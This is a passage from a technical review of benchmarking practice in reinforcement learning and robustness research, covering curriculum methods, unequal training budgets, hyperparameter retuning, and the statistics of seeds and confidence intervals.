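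Which unit is fairer depends on what is scarce. Interactions matter most for a physical robot, whereas in a fast simulator the learning itself may take most of the time. When Rutherford and colleagues timed training in Minigrid, a maze task, domain randomisation took 28 minutes, robust ACCEL 34 and robust PLR 39, so matching updates came fairly close to matching time. In a robot navigation task, however, the same three methods took 42, 98 and 84 minutes.

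### Unfinished episodes and the randomisation baseline

Coward and colleagues gave every method 245.76 million interactions, including all those in which the agent did not learn and those of both PAIRED students. They also corrected how earlier code ran domain randomisation, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.

Under PLR, the student plays each level for a fixed number of steps, restarting it whenever an episode ends, and then moves on to a new batch of levels. If a round lasts 256 steps and an episode takes 100, the student finishes two episodes and gets 56 steps into a third before the round ends. In a maze where the only reward comes at the goal, the student gets no feedback on whether those 56 steps were leading there.

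Losing the ends of episodes is worthwhile in PLR because several attempts at one level give a better estimate of its score. Domain randomisation doesn't score levels, so it gains nothing from this tradeoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an unfinished episode continues in the next round, and a new level begins whenever an episode ends. Running domain randomisation inside PLR's loop cuts off the ends of episodes and also exposes the agent to fewer different levels. Coward and colleagues therefore wrote separate code for domain randomisation.

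They then compared their results with those of two earlier libraries, DCD and minimax, on the same kind of test mazes:

| Average success (%) | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | ACCEL | ACCEL's lead over randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD | 62 | 71 | 75 | 13 |
| minimax | 55 | 70 | 73 | 18 |
| JaxUED | 69 | 66 | 72 | 3 |

With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 5 points for each method, the 3-point lead has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. ACCEL also had more interactions than domain randomisation in this table, because Coward and colleagues counted interactions the way the earlier libraries did. The handling of unfinished episodes may explain much of the baseline's improvement, but the libraries also differ in other ways.

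The range of random levels also affects scores. Random mazes had up to 60 walls in the comparison above. When Coward and colleagues lowered the limit to 25, domain randomisation's score fell from 69% to 54%, a bigger change than most of the gaps between methods. That was still above robust PLR's 46%. Researchers who use domain randomisation as a baseline should therefore tune its range of levels as carefully as they tune the new method.

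### When the scores miss useful levels

Rutherford and colleagues compared the leading methods on four tasks. Two of them use JaxNav, a simulator in which either one robot or four must steer around obstacles using laser range readings. The others are Minigrid and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals also change between levels. They matched the methods differently on each task:

| Task | Seeds | What they matched |
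|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Computing time with ACCEL |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | Updates |
| Minigrid | 10 | Updates, with nearly equal computing time |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | Computing time with PLR |

The learning algorithm's settings were tuned for the baseline, domain randomisation, and then reused for every method. With four robots, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than domain randomisation.

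To find out why, they examined which levels these methods choose. A student has little to gain from a level that it always solves, and it rarely gets useful feedback from one that it never solves. They therefore measured learnability:

$$p(1-p)$$

where p is the student's success rate on the level. It peaks at 0.25 when the student succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and is zero at 0% or 100%.

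Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 single-robot levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0% to 100%, and scored each one. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the student had already mastered. They suspect that the value function is the cause, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings has trouble predicting its return.

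The buffers had the same problem:

| Levels | Average learnability | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR's buffer, scored by PVL | 0.01 | 85 |
| PLR's buffer, scored by MaxMC | 0.02 | 84 |
| ACCEL's buffer, scored by MaxMC | 0.01 | 97 |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59 |

The levels that PLR and ACCEL had selected were hardly more learnable than random ones.

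The last row comes from a new method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). At regular intervals, it has the student play thousands of random levels without learning, measures the success rate on each, and keeps the most learnable levels for training. SFL clearly beat the other methods on four-robot JaxNav. But all methods got the same number of updates on this task, and an SFL run took about 25 hours on one type of machine, compared with 18 for ACCEL, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation. SFL also led on single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, where all methods had the same computing time. Tuning doesn't explain its lead, since SFL had fewer tuning runs on JaxNav (60) than PLR (90) or ACCEL (270).

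SFL needs tasks that end in clear success or failure, and the many extra episodes it runs are practical only in a fast simulator.

### Testing each agent on its worst levels

Researchers often test agents on a few mazes designed by hand, but results on those may not reflect performance on levels in general. Rutherford and colleagues added a test that looks for each agent's weaknesses:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
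2. Have the agent play 10 episodes on each.
3. Find the levels with the lowest success rates, such as the worst 1%.
4. Play new episodes on those levels and report the average success rate from the new episodes only.

The result is a form of conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution.

The new episodes are needed because a level can look hard through bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of the 10,000 levels. In 10 episodes per level, it will fail every time on about 10 levels and succeed just once on about 98. The worst 100 levels will then show an average success rate of about 9%, although none of them is harder than the rest. In new episodes, the same 100 levels will average close to 50%.

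Reusing the first episodes could also change a ranking, because it can lower an erratic agent's score by many points but doesn't affect an agent that always gets the same result on a given level. New episodes remove this bias, but they can still make an agent look slightly better than it is on its worst levels, because bad luck in the first episodes puts some ordinary levels into the selection.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, run two sets of episodes on every level. They rank the levels by one set and score them by the other, then swap the sets and repeat. They calculate that if the same four episodes per level were used for both ranking and scoring, an agent with a true success rate of 50% on every level would appear to succeed only 19% of the time on its worst quarter of levels.

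The worst-case test separated methods that performed similarly on other tests. On single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar success over the full set of 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels. On Minigrid, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed mazes, and SFL again led on the worst random levels. With half as many walls, the Minigrid methods were close even on their worst levels. SFL's advantage in mazes may therefore matter only to someone who expects difficult mazes.

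### Whether better estimates rescue regret

These results could mean that regret is a poor guide to useful levels, or only that MaxMC and PVL estimate it badly. Rutherford and colleagues found support for the second explanation. On single-robot JaxNav, they restricted sampling to solvable levels, where a perfect agent always succeeds, so that regret was close to 1 − p. A version of SFL that scored levels by 1 − p matched ordinary SFL on both the worst-case test and the hand-designed levels.

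This version is impractical because it has to know which levels are solvable. It did poorly when it wasn't restricted to solvable levels, since impossible levels have p = 0 and get the highest score. Rutherford and colleagues also tried a similar score that gives zero to levels the student never solves. It worked about as well as learnability on JaxNav but did worse on XLand-Minigrid, so an accurate estimate of regret may not be enough on every task.

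*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better estimate of regret called maximised negative advantage (MNA). It compares the highest return the value function predicts during a stretch of play with how that stretch turns out. If the student's predicted return rises to 0.8 as it nears the goal but then drops to 0.3 after a wrong turn, the shortfall is 0.5. MNA averages these shortfalls over the episode and gives zero to any level the student has never solved.

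Mead and colleagues compared it with the older scores over eight runs each, using the same number of student updates for every method. They tested agents in ordinary mazes and in mazes where the agent must fetch a key to open a door:

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes (%) | Mazes with a key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76 | 52 |
| SFL | 88 | 68 |
| PLR, PVL | 75 | 3 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83 | 29 |
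| PLR, MNA | 92 | 84 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87 | 45 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86 | 72 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91 | 90 |

The three PLR rows differ only in the score, so they are the best evidence that the estimate matters. In mazes with a key, PLR with either older score does much worse than domain randomisation, while PLR with MNA does much better.

The result did not hold in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. MaxMC beat MNA with both PLR and ACCEL, and SFL never solved 18 of the 20 test puzzles. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, so SFL has few useful ones to find. Mead and colleagues also reused their maze settings for every method, some of which might have done better with settings tuned for Sokoban.

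In the reported timings for ordinary mazes, PLR took 6.9 hours and domain randomisation took 11.3. With equal numbers of learning updates, PLR should take at least as long as domain randomisation. The update budget may include rounds without learning. If so, the replay methods would have learned less often than domain randomisation, which would make their lead more impressive.

The same paper introduces DEGen, a teacher that builds each level as the student explores it. Comparing methods after the same number of updates favours DEGen, because it takes about four times as long as PLR or ACCEL to complete them. In the smaller mazes with a key, DEGen scored 93%, barely above ACCEL with MNA. In mazes of 21 by 21 squares, it scored 80%, against 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, both with MNA.

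*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) improves PVL by adding a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in the level. Its teacher also favours levels that help the student on other levels, so better regret estimates account for only part of any gain. The main baselines are domain randomisation, robust PLR, ACCEL and ADD, which generates levels with a diffusion model. SFL appears only in a separate test on JaxNav.

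Cho and colleagues report their own method after 10,000 updates and the baselines after both 10,000 and 20,000. In mazes, their method at 10,000 updates matched or beat every baseline at 20,000. The comparison with domain randomisation is also close to fair in computing time, since 10,000 updates of the new method took 13.8 hours and 20,000 of domain randomisation took 12.4 hours. They stopped at 10,000 because scores had risen and fallen after about that point in one long run of their method and one of ACCEL. The lead at 10,000 updates may therefore not hold later in training.

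Some recent gains in mazes don't depend on regret. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses a teacher that starts with an empty room and adds walls each time the student solves the current maze. The teacher is designed to choose levels by PVL later, but in mazes it never reached that stage within the 20,000-update budget. The method still averaged 98% on ten difficult hand-made mazes, compared with around 80% for PLR and ACCEL. On 1,000 random mazes the range was much narrower, from 95.0% for domain randomisation to 99.4% for the new method. The comparison used five seeds and left out SFL.

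### Starting with easy levels

ACCEL also usually starts with very easy levels, which may explain some of its success. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested this by starting it from ordinary random levels instead. The easy start made little difference in mazes, where ACCEL's success rate was 90% with it and 88% without. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, ACCEL's average return was 203 with the easy start and 141 without, while PLR's was 103. The easy start accounts for about 60% of ACCEL's lead over PLR on that task.

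Gilewicz and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, with 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. Each curriculum had five seeds and the same number of interactions, 300 million for one robot and a billion for each of the others. They counted play without learning, but not the play of PAIRED's antagonist, so PAIRED used twice as much simulation. One of their controls is domain randomisation with every level reduced to a tenth of its full difficulty. These are some of the success rates for two of the robots, in per cent:

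| Curriculum | Go1, random levels | Go1, new terrain types | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, new terrain types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |
| Robust PLR, PVL | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Robust PLR, learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
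| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| Difficulty raised after success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |

On random levels, domain randomisation with easy levels beats ACCEL on both robots, even though it does not select levels. If ordinary domain randomisation had been the only baseline, ACCEL's teacher would have appeared to improve performance by 19 points on Go1 and 34 on Barkour.

However, the choice of test levels favours the easy curricula. Most of the robots rarely solved full-difficulty levels, so Gilewicz and colleagues used random levels at a quarter of full difficulty for their main results. These are closer to the levels used in easy training than to those used in ordinary domain randomisation. On terrain types that no curriculum had trained on, ACCEL leads the easy version by 6.5 points on Go1 and 10 on Barkour, so its way of choosing levels seems to help there. The simple rule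 in the last row, which robotics researchers already use, beats ACCEL in all four columns, though some of the gaps are small.

The benchmark also gives mixed results for learnability. When robust PLR scored levels by learnability instead of PVL, success on new terrain types rose for all five robots, but success on random levels fell slightly for four. The same change in a version of ACCEL lowered success on new terrain types for four of the five robots. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Gilewicz and colleagues changed only the score and did not add SFL's regular search through thousands of new levels, so they did not test the full method that did well in *No Regrets*.

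## Training steps and episodes in robust reinforcement learning

Many methods for training robust agents change how the agent learns rather than which environments it trains in, often by training it against an adversary. Comparing these methods also requires choosing the unit of training carefully, because episodes vary in length and any adversary needs training too.

### Episodes of different lengths

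An episode ends when a walking robot falls, so 1,000 episodes give 200,000 steps of practice to a robot that falls after 200 steps and 1,000,000 to one that stays upright for 1,000. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, collects a batch of steps before each round of learning. With the 2,048-step batches that Chen and colleagues use in RobustRLlib, the first robot gets 97 rounds of learning and the second gets 488.

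When agents train for equal numbers of episodes, the difference in their training steps tends to grow, because an agent that learns to stay upright has longer episodes. Equal episode counts also put adversarial training at a disadvantage. If an adversary makes the agent fall after 300 steps instead of 800, the agent gets less than half the training from that episode. The bias reverses in a maze where reaching the goal ends the episode, because the best agents have the shortest episodes.

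Software libraries define steps and episodes differently. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives examples from Atari games, a common test for agents. The agent usually acts once every four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million steps. Two popular libraries, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, end an episode by default whenever the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium end it only when the game is over. In a game with three lives, 1,000 episodes in CleanRL or Stable-Baselines3 could therefore be about 333 in Dopamine or Gymnasium.

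### Steps spent training an adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, introduced a method called ATLA. A second network, the adversary, slightly alters what the agent observes, without changing the robot's true position or speed. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between two phases:

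1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays against it and learns from that play.
2. The agent stays fixed while the adversary collects new play and learns from it.

If training alternates between the agent and the adversary in batches of equal size, 5 million steps of training for the agent require 10 million steps of simulation. On a physical robot, the adversary's steps take as much time and cause as much wear as the agent's, so a budget for robot time should include them. A comparison of how much practice two agents had should count only their own steps. A paper needs to report both the agent's steps and the total, because a reader can't work out one from the other without knowing how training alternates.

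*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) suggests that training the adversary could be ATLA's bottleneck and proposes a different adversary. It compares ATLA with each adversary in a second, shorter set of training runs (2 million steps on three tasks and 5 million on a fourth) and concludes that its own adversary trains robust agents faster when computation is limited. Both versions use an adversary, so this doesn't show how either compares with plain PPO after equal training.

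### The main results of RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones. Online methods interact with the environment as they learn, and offline methods learn from a fixed set of about a million recorded steps. The main comparison tests 14 of the robust methods and all six standard ones on tasks that include walking, moving objects, navigating and driving.

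Chen and colleagues tested the agents under 220 altered conditions, half for online methods and half for offline ones, with five seeds and 20 test episodes per condition. They grouped the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% and the most severe by 40%.

Robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points on the normalised score at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, while the scores of both groups fell. This lead is partly due to the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its own base algorithm, where the benchmark included one:

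| Robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changing how the agent learns | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changing the training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changing how the agent learns | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changing the training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generating future steps with a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

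The last group has the largest lead over the average standard method. But all three of its methods build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm, and they beat IQL by only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

In a separate set of 44 conditions on Hopper, the best online method depended on what changed. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomisation to the standard algorithm SAC, did best when the robot's physics changed or its commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, an extension of ATLA, did best when observations or actions changed, although its designers intended it only for altered observations. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict where it will do best.

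### Unequal budgets in the main comparison

The methods had very different amounts of training:

| Methods | Training budget |
|---|---|
| SAC and the two robust methods based on it | 1 million steps |
| PPO, RARL-PPO and RARL-TRPO | 2 million steps |
| ATLA and ATLA-SA | 2,441 batches of 2,048 steps, or about 5 million |
| Nine of the twelve offline methods | 1 million updates on batches of 256 |
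| RORL | 3 million updates on walking and door-opening tasks, 1 million on others |
| RAMBO | 2 million updates on walking and door-opening tasks, 1 million on others |
| RFQI | 500,000 updates on batches of 1,000 |

RFQI makes half as many updates as most offline methods but processes almost twice as many recorded steps, 500 million compared with 256 million. It is also the only method in the comparison that keeps its best checkpoint instead of its last. Chen and colleagues made this exception because they thought keeping the last checkpoint would break RFQI's mechanism, but the exception may also raise RFQI's score relative to the others.

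They defend the unequal online budgets in three ways. PPO learns only from recent experience, so it usually needs more steps than SAC, which reuses old experience. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, PPO also took less computing time despite its larger budget: 0.8 hours for 2 million steps, compared with 1.6 hours for 1 million steps of SAC. For ATLA, they kept the official settings and point out that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had also compared 5 million steps of ATLA with 2 million of PPO.

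The first two arguments are reasonable for PPO and SAC, but they don't justify giving ATLA more steps than PPO. ATLA trains its agent with PPO, so it can reuse experience as well as PPO can, and its extra steps take extra time. Keeping the official settings makes the comparison consistent with the earlier paper but repeats that paper's confounder. ATLA's gain over PPO combines the effects of the adversary and of 2.5 times as many steps. For ATLA-SA, the gain also includes the effect of a network with memory, which the PPO baseline lacks.

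Training PPO for 5 million steps would help separate these effects. Chen and colleagues report PPO at 1 million and 2 million steps, but not at 5 million. They justify the second million steps by showing that PPO was still learning, so it might well have improved further with another 3 million. At the speed they measured, a 5-million-step run on Walker2d would take about two hours, and five seeds would take about ten hours.

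The extra steps can't explain every gain in the benchmark. DR-SAC trained for 1 million steps, as did SAC, and RARL-PPO, whose adversary pushes the robot, had the same 2-million-step budget as PPO. DR-SAC and RARL-PPO produced the 6.6-point gain in the table above. The 5.5-point gain is harder to interpret because two of the three methods behind it are ATLA and ATLA-SA.

### What the original ATLA results suggest

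Zhang, Chen and colleagues state that training PPO for longer has no effect on its performance under strong attacks, but they give no figures. Their results on Ant, a four-legged robot, help to test this claim, because the PPO and ATLA agents both trained for 10 million steps. When both used the same kind of network with memory, PPO's return under the strongest attack was −513 and ATLA's was 716. ATLA therefore had an advantage on this task even with equal agent training, although its adversary needed additional steps.

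On three other tasks, ATLA had 5 million steps and PPO had 2 million. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested ATLA-SA at several points during training. Its checkpoint at 40% of training had used 2 million agent steps, the same as PPO. These are returns under one strong attack, again for networks with memory:

| Task | PPO, 2 million steps | ATLA-SA, 2 million steps | ATLA-SA, 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
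| Hopper | 811 | 631 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d | 1,259 | 1,744 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,899 | 3,986 | 4,806 |

At 2 million steps, ATLA-SA trails PPO on Hopper and leads on the other two tasks by much less than it does at 5 million. This comparison somewhat disadvantages ATLA-SA, because its 2-million-step checkpoints come from unfinished runs. PPO might also have improved with 5 million steps. Adversarial training probably helps on some of these tasks, but the published lead is a poor estimate of how much.

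### Matched budgets for a humanoid and a robot arm

Chen and colleagues matched budgets more carefully in two further tasks in the Isaac Lab simulator. In one, a G1 humanoid robot learns to walk, and in the other, a robot arm opens a drawer. Every method builds on PPO and gets the same number of interactions, about 147 million for G1 and 157 million for the drawer.

These totals include the adversary's interactions. On G1, PPO ran for 1,500 iterations and ATLA for 750. Each ATLA iteration had one phase for the agent and one for the adversary, so ATLA's agent learned from half as many steps as PPO's. Under the same rule, ATLA's agent would have had 1 million steps in the main comparison instead of 5 million.

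Equal training budgets don't make every comparison fair. PPO trained under normal conditions, while ATLA trained against an adversary in environments with randomised physics. Comparing ATLA with DR-PPO, which also trained in randomised environments, is a better test of the adversary's contribution. SPiDR runs eight auxiliary simulations alongside each environment to estimate uncertainty, but Chen and colleagues matched only "retained primary" interactions, which appear to exclude these simulations.

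On the drawer task, SPiDR and DR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of tests, but SPiDR stayed within a safety limit on the arm's joints in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did. SPiDR's training accounts for this limit, so its advantage is unlikely to come only from the additional simulation.

### Retuning Rainbow for short training

Training PPO for 5 million steps might still understate its performance if the settings were chosen for 2 million. A well-known case from Atari games shows that settings chosen for one training length can determine the result of a comparison at another, though that case measured ordinary game scores, without attacks or altered conditions.

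*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict a game's next screens and trains its agent inside those predictions. When both were trained on about 100,000 steps of real play, or two hours, SimPLe outscored Rainbow, a leading algorithm whose settings came from runs of 50 million steps.

The paper tuned Rainbow only slightly for shorter training, trying six combinations of two settings on a single game, Pong, over a million steps. The best was Rainbow's original combination, in which the agent collects 20,000 steps of experience before it starts learning. That delay is a small part of a 50-million-step run but a fifth of a 100,000-step run.

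van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, made three changes to Rainbow for the short run:

- The agent started learning after 1,600 steps.
- It updated its network after every step instead of every fourth.
- It looked 20 steps ahead instead of three when using rewards to estimate the value of an action.

The first two changes raise the number of updates in a 100,000-step run from about 20,000 to 98,400. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's published median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not searched exhaustively, so they expected further tuning to improve it again.

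*Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reported a more cautious result with another modified Rainbow, which beat SimPLe in exactly half the games. Together, the two papers are good evidence that SimPLe's original lead depended on a poorly tuned baseline, but weaker evidence that Rainbow is the better algorithm. The full version of SimPLe also took more than three weeks to train, far longer than Rainbow, so a comparison at equal computing time would have favoured Rainbow even more.

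### Settings that work at one length and fail at another

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied this problem by varying 12 settings for two agents on 26 Atari games, with five seeds each, for a total of 108,000 training runs. The agents were the retuned Rainbow and DrQ(ε), both designed for short training. The study compared runs of 100,000 agent steps with runs 100 times as long, at 10 million steps (40 million frames).

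To measure whether a setting needs retuning, they rank its possible values in each situation and see how far the ranks move. Values whose score ranges overlap share a rank. Here is an invented example with three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Score range, short runs | Rank | Score range, long runs | Rank | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50–60 | 1 | 60–70 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 35–45 | 2.5 | 80–90 | 2 | 0.5 |
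| C | 30–40 | 2.5 | 100–110 | 1 | 1.5 |

The largest possible change is 2, so dividing by it gives 1, 0.25 and 0.75. The consistency score is the average of these, 0.67. A score of zero means that every value kept its rank, so a higher score means less consistency. In general, for a setting with m values,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\text{highest rank}_i-\text{lowest rank}_i}{m-1}$$

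where the highest and lowest ranks are the largest and smallest rank numbers that value i gets in any situation.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good settings mostly transfer between the two agents, mostly don't transfer between training lengths, and don't transfer between games. They base the first conclusion partly on all scores between agents being below 0.5. That is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of m values without ties would give an average score of (m + 1)/(3m), or 0.40 for five values. The scores between games are hard to compare with the others because a value's highest and lowest ranks tend to be further apart over 26 games than over two agents. Unrelated rankings of a few values across 26 games would give a score close to 1.

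The individual results are stronger evidence that training length matters:

| Setting | 100,000 steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between updates | 1 is best, 6 does poorly | 6 is much better than 1 |
| Width of the convolutional layers | A quarter of the usual width is worst | A quarter of the usual width is best |
| Layer normalisation in the dense layers | Worse than no normalisation | Best option |
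| Steps of reward used to value an action | About 10 | As few as 1 |
| Adam's ε, a small constant in the optimiser | Below 0.00015 | 0.015 |

Differences between games could be just as large. In the long runs of DrQ(ε), a batch size of 4 was best in four games and worst in nearly all the others. For the retuned Rainbow, using one step of reward instead of ten improved the score on Gopher about 28-fold.

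These experiments ranked settings by ordinary performance and did not measure robustness or compare training methods. But they suggest that if one method's settings are chosen using short runs and another's using long ones, a robustness comparison at either length favours the method tuned for that length.

### Choosing the length to suit the question

Castro, who also worked on the study of consistency, recommends that researchers state their training length and explain how it relates to their question. Atari experiments have ranged from 400,000 frames to 200 million, a 500-fold difference. He thinks limited computing and some arbitrariness explain most of these choices. As a counterexample, he cites BBF, an agent designed for 100,000 steps, which its developers trained for longer to check that it would keep improving.

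Researchers studying how well robust agents learn from scarce robot time should train them for a short, fixed number of interactions, including the adversary's. Someone with a fast simulator may instead want to know which method ends up most robust, and should train each one until its performance stops improving. Castro notes that this point will probably differ between games.

You can't tell from performance under normal conditions when to stop training. On Hopper, ATLA-SA's normal return fell slightly, from 3,440 after a fifth of its training to 3,291 at the end, while its return under attack rose from 716 to 2,244. The return under attack had reached 3,181 after four fifths of training, so the last million steps may have made the agent less robust.

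## Choosing the number of runs and stating how certain a ranking is

Even when two methods have the same budget and settings, their scores vary with the training seed and with the images or episodes used for testing. A ranking means little unless the gaps between methods are large compared with this variation, and the smallest gap a study can detect depends largely on the number of runs.

### Four sources of chance

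A score varies by chance with the training seed, the sample of test images or episodes, and the random starting points of attacks. It also varies with the tuning, because a second search would probably pick slightly different settings.

Attack randomness is usually the smallest of these sources of variation. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four published models, and robust accuracy hardly changed. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) tested fixed models three times each and found that results varied by around 0.1 points. One AutoAttack run per model is therefore normally enough, and the computation saved can be used to train more models.

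### More runs or more test episodes

Suppose a study trains n agents and tests each one for m episodes. The variance of the mean score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}$$

where σ_seed is the standard deviation between agents' true average scores and σ_episode is the standard deviation between episodes of one agent. The square root of this variance is the standard error. With invented standard deviations of 10 between seeds and 30 between episodes, it comes out as follows:

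| Runs | Episodes per run | Variance from seeds | Variance from episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error more than using ten times as many episodes. With five runs, the standard error cannot fall below 4.5, however many episodes are used.

A common mistake is to treat the 100 episodes in the first row as independent. That gives a standard error of 3.2 instead of 5.4, so the score looks much more certain than it is.

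The best number of episodes depends on their cost. If training one agent costs C and testing it for one episode costs c, the most efficient choice is

$$m=\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

For a million training steps and 1,000-step episodes, this is about 95 episodes per agent. Any simulation time left over should go into more agents.

Classifiers from different training runs are usually tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. Training more models therefore barely reduces the standard error of 0.5 percentage points that comes from using 10,000 test images. Comparing two methods on the same images removes much of this error from the difference in their accuracy.

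### Measured variation between seeds

Robust accuracy varies little between seeds in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet five times with each of two methods and tested it with a 100-step PGD attack. Standard adversarial training averaged 52.6% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and the new method averaged 54.91% with a standard deviation of 0.13. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also found little variation over five seeds. For attacks that change only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs.

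A standard deviation from five runs is uncertain. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured value of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about 0.11 to 0.52. A lead of 2.3 points is large enough to trust across that range, but a lead of 0.3 may not be.

Certified robustness can vary far more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Their clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but the share of 100 test images on which a verifier could prove each network robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks trained to spot frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of this share was up to 11.8 points.

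Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gains in these papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none gave confidence intervals. The results from the ten digit networks show that stable clean accuracy is no evidence of stable robustness, but they don't show that the gains in the surveyed papers were due to chance. The ten networks had ordinary training, whereas methods designed for certification may give steadier results, and the figure of 28.9 comes from the perturbation limit with the most variation.

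A seed that produces a high score on one set of images may or may not do so on another. When Le and Cao split the 100 images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher for digits, but as low as 0.31 for Mars.

### Repeating the training without repeating the tuning

Most studies tune each method once and then retrain it with several seeds. The resulting runs share the same settings, which may be unusually good or bad.

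Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of randomness change benchmark results. They used five tasks, including image classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 models while holding the other sources fixed. Drawing a new sample of training and test data caused the most variance, and new initial weights generally caused less than half as much. They also ran 20 independent tuning searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods. Randomness in the search caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

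If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the average correlation between runs that share settings, the mean of k runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

With ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.36V for five runs and 0.216V for fifty. Adding more runs never reduces it below 0.2V, the variance for five fully independent repetitions.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend tuning once and varying everything else, including the data split, as a compromise. Depending on the task, this was eventually as precise as 2 to 100 repetitions of the whole process, including tuning. Varying only the initial weights was never more precise than about two full repetitions. A hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for the compromise. The experiments measured ordinary performance, so these figures may differ for robustness.

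### An interval for the difference between two methods

The separate intervals for two methods can overlap even when one method is clearly better, so the quantity to estimate is the difference between them. Pairing the runs makes that estimate more precise.

Suppose model A withstands attacks on 5,200 of 10,000 test images and model B on 5,100. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% interval of −0.4 to 2.4 points for the 1-point difference. But in the per-image records, only A survives on 400 images, only B survives on 300, and the models have the same result on the other 9,300. Accounting for this reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.71 points to 0.26 and narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 1.5, so A is the more robust of these two models.

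A claim about methods needs an interval across training runs. Researchers can pair these too, by giving both methods the same seeds and data splits. The variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

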